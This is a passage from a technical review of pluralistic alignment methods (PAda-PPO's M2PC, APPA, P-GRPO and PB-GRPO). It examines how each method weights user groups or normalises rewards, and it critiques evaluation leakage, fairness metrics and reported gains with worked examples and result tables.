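The most impressive numbers come from M2PC, the clustering step that produces the two reference models. Fu and colleagues tested those models directly on the validation set. The table compares the version with explanations to a rule that uses no language model and predicts "low" for every minority user and "high" for every majority user. The rule's scores are calculated from the rating counts for the whole dataset.

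| Method | Macro F1, minority | Macro F1, majority | F1, low ratings, all users | Macro F1, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Two group models | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Simple rule | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The group models raise overall macro F1 from 0.55 to 0.76, but knowing the group labels alone would give 0.78, so most of the gain could come from sorting users into generous and harsh raters.

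Within the minority, the group models do much better than the rule, 0.63 against 0.39, so they can distinguish some of those users' good experiences from their bad ones. This is the paper's best evidence that minority users benefit. Results got worse for majority users, whose F1 for low ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.08, and to zero with the reasoning prompt alone. The models therefore rarely detect when a usually generous user is unhappy with a reply.

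### Did the ratings help choose the group?

If M2PC's perplexity calculation includes the ratings, M2PC chooses a model using the same ratings that the model is then meant to predict. A low rating is about eight times as common in the minority as in the majority, so even one would make M2PC much more likely to choose the minority's model for that conversation.

The paper and its appendices suggest, but don't confirm, that the text used for clustering includes the ratings. The formulas use the same text to choose a group and to train that group's model, which has to learn to predict ratings. Fu and colleagues' diagram also shows pairs of explanations and scores going into the clustering. Removing the scores but keeping the explanations would not solve the problem, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the explanations knowing the ratings.

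The results suggest the same. From the conversation alone, the single fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.24 on low ratings, and choosing between two models raised it to 0.60. It would be surprising if the wording of a conversation revealed so much about the user's group and so little about the user's satisfaction. The PAda-PPO policies, which seem to make their predictions without choosing a group model, never got above 0.36. Using ratings to choose a reference model during PPO training is legitimate, since the training data contains them. The concern is with the 0.76, and repeating the validation test without ratings or explanations in the perplexity calculation would resolve it.

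The initial groups, which come from the rating-based labels, also seem to account for most of the improvement. With 20 clusters in each group at the start, macro F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.74 after one round of clustering, which changed the split only to 18–22. The next four rounds gave 0.76, 0.71, 0.73 and 0.71. Fu and colleagues report the best round, chosen on the same validation data, but this inflates the result only slightly, since the average across five rounds and five starting numbers of clusters is 0.73.

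Results were uneven within the minority. Fu and colleagues divided each group into smaller clusters and calculated a weighted F1 for each. In the version with explanations, every majority subgroup scored at least 0.71, while several minority subgroups scored between 0.20 and 0.34. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the method serves some minority subgroups badly, but these low scores are weak evidence because each of those subgroups has only four or five members. The paper calls the members users, but they must be rated exchanges, because the subgroup sizes add up to 766. Fu and colleagues also take small subgroups that outscore the largest ones as a sign that the model captures diverse preferences. This is weak evidence too, because a subgroup with only high ratings gets a perfect score if the model always predicts "high".

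### What would show a benefit for minority users

No replication or follow-up of PAda-PPO appears to have been published by December 2026. A convincing one would need to define groups without using the test ratings, for example by asking people beforehand whether they want comfort or advice. It would also need to put all of each person's conversations in either the training data or the test data, and report results for PPO and PAda-PPO separately for each group over several random seeds. *SAFO* (2026), which trains models to simulate survey answers, already reports both the gap for the worst-served group and the variation between seeds.

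Harsh raters are still worth identifying, provided the information comes from their past ratings. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, predicted the ratings of 90 real users in Chinese conversations about planning tasks such as travel. Their system could use a user's ratings from other kinds of task, but not from the kind being tested. On a subset of 20 users, a language model without this history had an F1 of 0.05 on dissatisfied turns. Adding a summary of the history raised the F1 to 0.35, and also matching the predictions to each user's usual spread of scores raised it to 0.41.

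They also tried copying each user's rating of the most similar earlier turn. Over all 90 users, the copied ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the full system, so much of the agreement may come from users' scoring habits. The full system was clearly better on dissatisfied turns, with an F1 of 0.37 against 0.24. PAda-PPO needs a similar comparison with a baseline that uses only how generously each person rates.

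Even a perfect predictor of satisfaction would not by itself give minority users better replies. A developer would also have to use its predictions as the reward for a model that writes the replies, and then have those users rate the results.

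## APPA: group weights that change during PPO training

APPA (Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment), which Srewa and colleagues published in April 2026, changes its weights at every PPO update, whereas PAda-PPO uses the same penalty coefficient throughout training. APPA's weights balance user groups against each other, and the groups that the policy has served worst so far get the largest weights. APPA has no separate reward for individual users.

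APPA's formula adapts an older one with a single fixed setting, and the older one is easier to understand first.

### A family of rules from the minimum to the maximum

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study both rewards for individuals and rules for combining them. Their rewards have the same linear form as in the MaxMin-RLHF proof, with $k$ shared features and separate weights for each person. Once the pooled comparisons are enough to estimate the features accurately, the reward a person loses through errors in her own weights shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons she has made. Halving this loss therefore takes four times as many comparisons from her, however many other people contribute.

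In a test on Reddit summaries, with 5,373 comparisons from each of five annotators, personal rewards and rewards for two clusters of annotators both predicted choices better than a pooled reward. But the paper keeps its two approaches separate, so a developer either trains a policy for each person or cluster, or combines everyone's rewards and trains one policy for all.

To combine the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$ that a reply gets from $N$ people, Park and colleagues propose

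$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big),$$

with the plain average at $\alpha = 0$. The table shows the result for a reply that one person scores 0.9 and another 0.5. The last column gives the lower-scoring person's share of the influence when both rewards change slightly.

| $\alpha$ | Combined reward | Lower scorer's influence |
|---|---|---|
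| $-\infty$ (minimum) | 0.50 | 100% |
| −10 | 0.57 | 98% |
| −1 | 0.68 | 60% |
| 0 (average) | 0.70 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.83 | 2% |
| $\infty$ (maximum) | 0.90 | 0% |

A value of $\alpha$ means little without the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on choices as multiplying $\alpha$ by ten.

Park and colleagues justify the family with six properties from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision:

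- Monotonicity: raising one person's reward and lowering nobody's makes a reply better.
- Symmetry: it doesn't matter which person gets which reward.
- Continuity: a small change in rewards never makes the decision jump.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: someone who likes two replies equally has no effect on the choice between them.
- Translation independence: adding the same amount to everybody's rewards changes no choice.
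- The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle: moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, with the total unchanged, makes a reply better.

They present the whole family as having all six properties, but only finite negative values of $\alpha$ do. At $\alpha = 1$, a reply with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 has a combined reward of 0.72, while a reply with two rewards of 0.7 has 0.70, so the rule favours the unequal reply and violates the transfer principle. The average is 0.70 for both replies, so it does not favour the equal one either. The minimum satisfies the transfer principle in this example but fails monotonicity, since raising the 0.9 to 1 leaves it at 0.5. Translation independence also does not solve the problem of the groups' zero points that affects MaxMin-RLHF, because adding 10 to only one person's scores can still change the decision at every value of $\alpha$ except 0.

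This formula also differs from MaxMin-RLHF because it combines the groups' rewards for each reply separately, whereas MaxMin-RLHF compares their expected rewards under the whole policy. In the earlier example, where replies A and B each please only one group, MaxMin-RLHF leads to a policy that alternates between them. If the minimum applies to each reply, both replies score 0, and the reward doesn't encourage the policy to alternate.

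Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a related family of rules, $\big(\sum_i w_i r_i^p\big)^{1/p}$ with $p \le 1$, which runs from the weighted average at $p = 1$ down to the minimum. They object to running PPO on a combined reward because the developer has to train the policy again whenever the rule changes. With a KL penalty, a weighted sum needs no further training, because its best policy is proportional to $\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i}$, where $\pi_i$ is the best policy for reward $i$. Xiong and Singh therefore break the other rules down into a series of weighted sums with changing weights. APPA also uses changing weights, but within a single PPO run.

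Park and colleagues ran PPO with five values of $\alpha$, but the three rewards they combined measured the accuracy, coverage and coherence of a summary, not the preferences of different people. They published sample summaries without scores. The experiment therefore does not show how $\alpha$ affects groups of users.

### How each group scores an answer

APPA is a federated method, in which each group keeps its data and a central server trains the policy. The data are opinion surveys. In GlobalQA, drawn from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, each country is a group. In OpinionQA, the groups are parts of the US population, defined by characteristics such as party, religion, income or region.

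The policy reads a multiple-choice question and writes either a probability for each option or a ranking of the options. Its prompt asks what "a typical group" would choose and doesn't name a country or a population. Every group therefore judges the same answer, and the policy can at best find a good compromise. A complete answer is one line of numbers or letters, so the task is not conversational.

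To score an answer, a group needs data on how its own members would respond, but not every country was asked every question. A small model called PluralLLM estimates the missing results. Given a few of a group's survey results as examples, it predicts what share of the group would choose each option of a new question. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained it in *PluralLLM*. Each group updated a copy of the model on its own survey results, and a server averaged the copies, giving more weight to groups with larger datasets. The model stays frozen during PPO.

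The group's reward measures how close the policy's answer is to this prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- For probabilities on GlobalQA, the reward is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between distributions that ignores the order of the options.
- For probabilities on OpinionQA, whose options mostly lie on a scale, it is 1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale the probability would have to move. With four options, being wrong by one step costs a third of the reward.
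- For rankings, an option earns credit only in exactly the right place. With four options the places are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so swapping the last two options leaves 0.7 and swapping the first two leaves only 0.3.

A further 15% of the reward depends on the format, because the policy otherwise tended to write invalid answers, such as probabilities that didn't add up to 1. The groups send only their scores to the server.

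### How the weights change

The server keeps a running average of each group's rewards. If $\bar r_g$ is group $g$'s average reward in the latest batch, its history becomes

$$h_g \leftarrow 0.8\,h_g + 0.2\,\bar r_g.$$

About half of the old record remains after three updates, so one bad batch changes little. A reversed softmax then turns the histories into weights that add up to 1, with the largest weight for the lowest history:

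$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/T}}, \qquad T = 0.1.$$

The server also measures how evenly the current answers serve the groups. For each question it takes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the groups' rewards, and the fairness index is the average over questions of

$$\frac{1}{1 + (\sigma/\mu)^2}.$$

Equal rewards give an index of 1. If the index is at least 0.99, PPO trains on the groups' plain average reward. Otherwise it trains on

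$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big).$$

Take two groups with histories of 0.8 and 0.6. The gap is twice the temperature $T$, so the second group's weight is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the first's, which makes the weights about 0.12 and 0.88. Now suppose the policy's answer earns 0.9 from the first group and 0.5 from the second. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.2, so the index is about 0.92 and the adaptive rule applies:

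$$\log\frac{e^{0.12 \times 0.9} + e^{0.88 \times 0.5}}{2} \approx 0.29.$$

The average of the two rewards is 0.7 and the minimum is 0.5. APPA's aggregate is lower than both because its formula omits Park and colleagues' factor of $1/\alpha$, which has no obvious counterpart when every group has its own weight. For small exponents, the formula gives roughly the weighted average divided by the number of groups, which here is 0.55 / 2 ≈ 0.27.

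PPO responds to differences in the aggregate between answers, so a low aggregate does no harm by itself. An extra 0.1 for the second group raises the aggregate by about 0.05, while an extra 0.1 for the first raises it by about 0.005, so improvements for the neglected second group count about ten times as much. As that group's history recovers, its weight falls and the other group's rises.

All of this protection comes from the histories. APPA's weights are positive, and in Park and colleagues' family, positive values of $\alpha$ move the result towards the maximum reward. If two groups had equal histories, APPA would therefore very slightly prefer inequality, since rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 would give 0.355 and rewards of 0.7 and 0.7 would give 0.350. Histories also don't reflect disagreements that cancel out. If one group gets 0.9 and the other 0.5 on half the questions, and the reverse on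 the rest, both have a history of 0.7 and equal weights, even though each is badly served half the time.

APPA partly addresses the objection that the minimum rule counts only the worst-served group. In the earlier example, one group was stuck at 0.3 while another could rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The second group would start with a weight of 0.12, so its improvement would still count. Once its history reached 0.9, its weight would be about 0.002. The weights never reach zero, but at this temperature they can come very close.

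The weights also give groups a reason to understate their scores. Park and colleagues show how easily misreporting works under the minimum rule, using an example in which people state probabilities for two answers. One person thinks the first answer deserves 60% and everyone else thinks 20%. Honest reports give a combined figure of 33%, but the one person can raise it to exactly 60% by claiming 87%, however many others there are. Park and colleagues propose charging people for the effect their reports have on others. APPA has no such safeguard. In the two-group example, if the second group's true history were 0.8, it could raise its weight from 0.5 to 0.88 by reporting its scores at three quarters of their real values, and the server never sees the data that would expose this.

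### What the switch could do to PPO

When the fairness index crosses 0.99, the scale of the reward changes. With two groups, an answer that both score at 0.7 gets a reward of 0.35 under the adaptive rule with equal weights and 0.7 under the plain average. With eight groups all scoring it at 0.7, the reward would go from about 0.09 to 0.7.

This could make the value model's predictions inaccurate, because it learns to predict rewards on the old scale. Just after a switch to the average, nearly every answer would receive a higher reward than predicted, and PPO would make both good and bad answers more probable until the value model adjusted to the new scale. If averaging then let one group fall behind, the index could drop below 0.99 and the scale would change back.

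Srewa and colleagues whiten the rewards, which should prevent most of this. Whitening rescales the rewards in each batch to a standard deviation of 1 and usually shifts their mean to 0. The index covers a whole batch, so all answers in a batch use the same rule. Whitening therefore removes the difference in scale between batches.

How well this works depends on whether whitening comes before or after the KL penalty, which the paper doesn't specify. If it comes before, the penalty keeps the same strength relative to the reward. If it comes after, the penalty is stronger relative to the reward under the adaptive rule, by a factor of about the number of groups, and the switch suddenly weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference model.

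Whitening can't smooth the change in the weights. At an index of 0.99 and a mean reward of 0.7, two groups' rewards differ by about 0.14. If their histories differ by the same amount, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 just below the threshold and equal just above it. Using the weighted average $\sum_g \alpha_g r_g$ below the threshold would remove the jump in scale, and raising the temperature gradually would remove the jump in weights.

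The switch matters only for the probability tasks, where APPA's index ended above 0.99 in the runs with the two larger models. On the ranking tasks, the index ended between 0.70 and 0.89, so the adaptive rule probably applied throughout.

### An earlier version that was often just the average

The threshold was originally 0.9. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared an earlier adaptive rule with the average, the minimum and the maximum, using the Pew questions and Gemma-2-2B. They concluded that the adaptive rule was consistently fairer.

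For two of the rewards, Wasserstein distance and cosine similarity, the adaptive rule and the average have the same published scores. This is probably because the fine-tuned model's fairness indices on these measures, 0.98 and 0.97, were already above the threshold before PPO began, which made the adaptive rule equivalent to averaging. The 2026 version raised the threshold to 0.99 to keep the adaptive rule active for most of training.

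The adaptive rule didn't do best on the ranking task either. With the ranking reward described above, the worst-served country scored 0.47 under the average, 0.45 under the adaptive rule, 0.45 under the maximum and 0.44 under the minimum. The paper's text gives the adaptive rule's worst-group score as 0.61, but in its table that figure is the average over countries. The maximum rule rewards an answer for pleasing a single country, so its worst-group score should have been clearly the lowest. It wasn't, which suggests that the countries' preferences rarely conflicted or that the differences are noise. Srewa and colleagues note that this dataset may make it relatively easy to suit many groups at once.

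### Average, minimum and adaptive rules compared

The 2026 experiments covered both surveys, both tasks and three models: Gemma-2-2B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. The table shows 11 of the 12 combinations. Each cell gives the average score over groups, followed by the worst-group score.

| Task | Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, probabilities | Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
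| | Llama | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| | Qwen | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| GlobalQA, ranking | Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| | Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| | Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| OpinionQA, probabilities | Gemma | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
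| | Llama | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| OpinionQA, ranking | Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| | Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| | Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The paper's headline result, a worst-group gain of up to 28% over averaging, comes from Gemma on the GlobalQA ranking task, where averaging scored 0.359 and APPA scored 0.461. The median gain over the 11 combinations is about 6%. The 28% gain is partly due to averaging having lowered Gemma's worst-group score, which was 0.434 before any fine-tuning. APPA improved on that original score by only 6%. On the OpinionQA ranking task, supervised fine-tuning alone scored 0.318 for Gemma's worst-served group, higher than any PPO rule.

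The minimum rule beat APPA in three cases. With Llama and Qwen on the OpinionQA ranking task, it had slightly higher worst-group scores, though lower averages. With Qwen on OpinionQA probabilities, the combination missing from the table, its average was 0.823 and APPA's was 0.780. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the model's small size, which they think left too little contrast between groups for the weights to help. But Qwen did better with APPA than with the minimum rule on GlobalQA, so size can't be the whole explanation.

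More surprisingly, APPA beat the average rule on the average score in 10 of the 11 combinations. The average rule trains directly on that score, so with enough training it should be hard to beat. Training with the average rule seems to have failed for Qwen on GlobalQA probabilities, since the score ended at 0.726, slightly below the 0.730 before PPO, while the other two rules raised it by at least 0.08. Some of APPA's advantage may therefore come from how well PPO happened to train, or from the relative strength of the KL penalty, rather than from fairer weights. The groups' weights probably differed little on the probability tasks. For Gemma on GlobalQA, the worst-served country ended 0.018 below the average, which at a temperature of 0.1 makes its weight only about 1.2 times that of an average country. The published tables have no error bars, so repeated runs would be needed to separate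 these explanations.

### Reading the fairness index

Srewa and colleagues also compare the rules by their fairness index, which is hard to interpret because it ignores how high the rewards are. A policy with a reward of 0.2 for every group gets a perfect index.

The index also depends on where the reward scale starts. If an answer has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with one group's opinions and 0 with another's, the index is 0.5. The 2026 paper rescales cosines to run from 0 to 1, which turns these values into 0.9 and 0.5 and raises the index to 0.92. A threshold of 0.99 is therefore stricter for some rewards than for others.

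The worst-group scores are better evidence than the indices, which show an odd pattern. On GlobalQA probabilities, the average rule's index was 0.0300 to 0.0302 below the minimum rule's in eight of nine comparisons across three models and three measures, and nothing in the method predicts such a constant gap. In the 2025 comparison, which used Gemma and the same survey, both rules had indices of 0.98 or 0.99 on the Wasserstein and cosine measures.

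### One predictor for training and testing

All of these scores measure agreement with PluralLLM, which supplies both the reward in training and the target in testing. The test questions are new to the policy, but Srewa and colleagues use PluralLLM's predictions as a stand-in for the true survey results.

Suppose PluralLLM predicts that 70% of Nigerians would choose an option that only 40% actually choose. PPO rewards the policy for moving towards 70%, and the test then counts that as an improvement for Nigeria. Because all countries share its parameters, the predictor might also make them look more alike than they are, which would raise both the worst-group scores and the fairness index. A simple check would be to test against the real survey answers, which are available for many pairs of country and question.

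Even a perfect match with the surveys would leave individuals out. Each country or population is one client with one distribution of opinions, so a Nigerian who disagrees with most Nigerians affects the training only as a small part of Nigeria's percentages. Predicting how a population divides over a question is also different from answering one of its members. Srewa and colleagues leave longer writing to future work and call the design of group rewards for it an open problem. A chat reply would have no survey percentages to be compared with, so each group would need a reward model that can score free text, and the weights would be only as reliable as those models.

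## P-GRPO: judging a reply against its own user group's past rewards

APPA changes how much each group's reward counts in training. P-GRPO (Personalized GRPO), which Wang and colleagues at Apple published in March 2026, keeps the rewards the same but changes how training converts them into advantages. Each reward measures how well a reply suits one user, and P-GRPO compares it with past rewards from that user's group.

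### Easy and demanding users

Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Wang and colleagues suggest that users who like concise replies may usually give high rewards, while those who want highly technical replies give lower ones. In their illustration, the average reward is about 0.8 for the majority group and 0.3 for the minority group.

Suppose a training batch contains equal numbers of replies to the two groups, so its average reward is 0.55. If training compared every reply with that average, a reply to a minority user with a reward of 0.4 would get a negative advantage, even though it is better than that group usually gets. A reply to a majority user with a reward of 0.7 would get a positive advantage despite being poor by that group's standards.

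P-GRPO instead measures each reward $R$ against the mean $\mu_g$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$ of all the rewards that the user's own group $g$ has received so far in training:

$$A^{\text{P-GRPO}} = \frac{R - \mu_g}{\sigma_g}.$$

If $\sigma_g$ is 0.1 for both groups, the minority's reply now has an advantage of +1 and the majority's has −1. The method needs a group label for every user during training and assumes that the groups don't change over time.

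### An offset that mostly cancels

But ordinary GRPO compares replies only within a reply set, and in Wang and colleagues' formulas each set contains replies to one prompt for one user. GRPO therefore compares a demanding user's low rewards only with that user's other low rewards.

To see what P-GRPO changes, write $\mu_S$ and $\sigma_S$ for the mean and standard deviation of the reply set, then add and subtract $\mu_S$:

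$$\frac{R-\mu_g}{\sigma_g} = \frac{R-\mu_S}{\sigma_g} + \frac{\mu_S-\mu_g}{\sigma_g} = \frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_g}\,A^{\text{GRPO}} + \frac{\mu_S-\mu_g}{\sigma_g}.$$

The result is the GRPO advantage on a different scale, plus an offset. Take a minority user whose group has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and four invented replies:

| Reward | GRPO advantage | Rescaled | Offset | P-GRPO advantage |
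|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.45 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.34 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The offset is positive because these replies are better on average than the group's past ones. It is the same for all four replies, so their order depends only on the user's individual reward.

The offset that Wang and colleagues call a bias correction doesn't change the policy on average. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so it can't make every possible reply more likely. Suppose it generates reply A with probability 0.7 and reply B with probability 0.3, and either reply gets an extra advantage of 0.5. Each time it generates A, the extra advantage raises A's logit (the number that determines its probability) by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Each time it generates B, A's logit falls by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The average change in A's logit is therefore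 0.7 × 0.15 − 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.

On average, the rescaling changes only the size of the update. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt its own step size and leaves the direction of its expected gradient unchanged. *SocialRL* (2026), a paper on training social skills over several turns, reaches the same conclusion for large reply sets. P-GRPO replaces the step size for each prompt with one for each user group.

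With right-or-wrong rewards, the new step sizes hardly favour the minority. Rewards for a group that gets a correct answer 80% of the time have a standard deviation of 0.40, compared with 0.46 for a group that gets a correct answer 30% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the harder group slightly smaller steps.

An appendix example in an earlier version of the paper supports this reading. It assumes that a reply of quality $f$ earns a user in group $g$ the reward

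$$R = a_g f + b_g + \text{noise},$$

where $b_g$ is how generous the group is and $a_g$ is how strongly its rewards respond to quality. As Wang and colleagues point out, $b_g$ cancels in ordinary GRPO, so a group with low rewards is at no disadvantage for that reason. The factor $a_g$ doesn't cancel. A group whose rewards barely respond to quality has advantages that consist mostly of noise, and they argue that GRPO therefore serves that group worse. But P-GRPO divides the quality and the noise by the same number, so their proportions within a reply set stay the same.

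The offset can still affect training by chance. If all four replies in a set are wrong, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, while P-GRPO gives each −2 if the group's mean reward is 0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.4. These effects cancel over many reply sets, but a training run may include only a few sets for each prompt.

The GRPO formula in the paper divides each reply's contribution by its number of tokens, so the same offset has a larger effect on each token of a short reply. A positive offset therefore favours shorter replies, even when averaged over many samples. Offsets will tend to be positive while the policy improves, because $\mu_g$ still includes rewards from earlier, weaker versions of the policy. This could affect book reviews, but would hardly affect single-letter answers.

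A difference in average rewards has a stronger effect when the policy controls it, as when an agent chooses how often to search. A chat model can't choose easier users. In *Stratified GRPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents that answer questions with a search engine. One reply set could include attempts with no searches and attempts with several. They were concerned that agents trained with GRPO abandon strategies with low average rewards too early, so they compared each attempt mainly with others that had made the same number of searches. This improved average performance by up to 11.3 points over GRPO.

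### Predicting the next film

Wang and colleagues did their most detailed comparison on MovieLens-1M, a collection of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. The policy receives a user's age range, gender, occupation and a list of recently watched films. It must then pick the film the user watched next from four candidates, three of them chosen at random. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and correct formatting earns another 0.1.

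This task has a right answer for each user and involves no conversation. A clustering algorithm sorted users into ten groups by age, gender and occupation, so members of a group may have quite different tastes in films.

The table includes variational preference learning, which infers a vector for each user from a few comparisons.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|
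| GRPO | 0.7190 | 0.125 |
| Variational preference learning | 0.7531 | 0.232 |
| P-GRPO | 0.7566 | 0.113 |

P-GRPO improves accuracy over GRPO by 3.8 points but narrows the gap between groups by only 1.2 points, so most of the gain looks like a general improvement rather than a correction in favour of neglected groups. P-GRPO is about as accurate as variational preference learning, but its gap between groups is half as large.

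The same paper gives accuracies of 63.79% for GRPO and 65.77% for P-GRPO, using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and four candidate films. These figures must come from a different evaluation. Averaging over groups instead of users couldn't account for the difference, because with ten groups and a gap of 0.113, nearly all the test users would have to belong to the worst-served group. A different model or a different saved version of the policy is a simpler explanation. P-GRPO is ahead in both comparisons, by 2.0 points in this one and 3.8 in the other. It also stayed ahead of GRPO with up to 11 candidates, though its accuracy fell as the number rose.

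P-GRPO's reward also rose faster during training. Both methods used the same learning rate and other settings, but P-GRPO changes the size of the advantages and therefore the effective size of the updates. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method would show how much of the faster rise comes from judging replies against their own group's past rewards.

### Does the grouping matter?

Wang and colleagues found that P-GRPO did worse in training with all users in one group than with ten groups. When they assigned users to the ten groups at random, the most extreme form of label noise, P-GRPO showed no gain. They conclude that P-GRPO depends on having good groups.

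The two tests are nearly the same because ten random groups each have about the same mean and standard deviation as the whole population. Both tests compare meaningful groups with what is effectively the single global average used in REINFORCE++.

The size of the benefit is also hard to explain. If the best and worst groups differ by 12.5 points, differences between group averages account for at most about 2% of the variance in right-or-wrong rewards at 72% accuracy. Replacing the global average with group averages therefore removes very little noise, and the standard deviations barely differ between groups. Runs with several random seeds would show whether the benefit is reliable.

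Results from mathematics training suggest that the effect of scaling may also depend on the model's size. With models of about 1.5 billion parameters, Ge and colleagues found that a separate scale for each prompt beat both a global scale and no scaling. At 7 billion, they found no statistically significant difference between the three.

### Reviews and song descriptions

The other three tasks involve writing. For the first, Wang and colleagues invented seven reviewers, including a 13-year-old pop fan who hates metal and a museum curator who loves classical music, and had a language model write song reviews in each reviewer's style. The second uses real book reviews from Goodreads. The third uses KGRec, a dataset of listening histories, and the policy must describe the song a user will play next.

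The scores measure similarity to a reference text. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts' meanings.

| Task | Model | ROUGE-1, GRPO | ROUGE-1, P-GRPO | Cosine, GRPO | Cosine, P-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reviewers | Qwen3-8B | 0.608 | 0.627 | 0.581 | 0.615 |
| | Gemma-2B | 0.604 | 0.613 | 0.709 | 0.715 |
| Goodreads | Qwen3-8B | 0.608 | 0.614 | 0.527 | 0.530 |
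| | Gemma-2B | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.533 | 0.542 |
| KGRec | Qwen3-8B | 0.434 | 0.465 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| | Gemma-2B | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.307 | 0.313 |

P-GRPO scored higher than GRPO in 21 of 24 comparisons, including those using two other versions of ROUGE, but most of the gains are small. The Goodreads test has about 5,000 reviews, so a difference of about 0.002 in ROUGE-1 could be chance. Gemma's gain of 0.0008 is below that level, and Qwen's gain of 0.006 is above it.

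One of the larger reported gains is probably inflated by a copying error. On KGRec, the main results give Qwen3-8B with P-GRPO a score of 0.1067 on ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, but the detailed results in the appendix give 0.0856. The first number is identical to Gemma's score on the same task. GRPO scored 0.0790, so the true improvement is more likely 8% than 35%.

Both methods scored far above Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) on ROUGE. This is unsurprising because their rewards used the same similarity measures as the test, while GDPO learned from pairs of preferred and rejected texts. However, GDPO had the highest cosine similarity of the three on KGRec with Qwen3-8B.

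A language model judge with access to the reference texts preferred P-GRPO's texts to GRPO's in every group on Goodreads and KGRec. P-GRPO training had little effect on general knowledge, lowering scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by at most 0.6 points.

The Goodreads dataset came without user profiles, so Wang and colleagues grouped reviews by their star rating, which also appears in the prompt. The policy learns to write like a two-star or a five-star review rather than like a group of people, since one person could have written both. Only the invented reviewers have groups with clearly different preferences and styles, and both models improved on all four measures for those reviewers.

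### Training on whole conversations

Wang and colleagues at Amazon, a separate team, moved closer to open conversation with preference-batched GRPO (PB-GRPO). PB-GRPO rates whole conversations with simulated users rather than single answers, and the policy must infer what each user wants as the conversation goes on.

One simulated user is a 20-year-old design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She opens by saying she feels worn out and someone is always measuring her against others. She wants a patient listener but doesn't tell the policy. She opens up if it listens and acknowledges the pressure, but withdraws and gives shorter answers if it offers advice or mentions successful designers.

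The team made 128 such characters for training, four for each of 32 hidden preferences. Characters with the same preference differ in personality and situation. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, played all of them, and each conversation lasted up to eight rounds. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, received the character's description and the conversation so far, but not the hidden preference.

Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the conversations, with access to the hidden preference. The reward is the score from 0 to 1 that it gave at the end of each conversation, taking earlier mistakes and recoveries into account.

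For each character $q$, the policy holds $G$ separate conversations, which form the reply set. PB-GRPO compares each conversation with the others in its set, as GRPO does, but divides by a standard deviation calculated across all the characters in the same preference group $B_k$:

$$A_{q,i} = \frac{r_{q,i}-\mu_q}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \frac{1}{|B_k|\,G}\sum_{q \in B_k}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_{q,i}-\mu_q)^2.$$

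The mean $\mu_q$ belongs to one character's reply set, so P-GRPO's offset doesn't arise. Only the scale comes from the group.

This solves a practical problem with small reply sets. Suppose four conversations score 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48. Their standard deviation is only 0.014, so GRPO gives the best and worst advantages of +1.41 and −1.41, even though all four are almost equally good. If the standard deviation across the preference group is 0.2, PB-GRPO gives them +0.1 and −0.1. Sets with larger differences get larger advantages.

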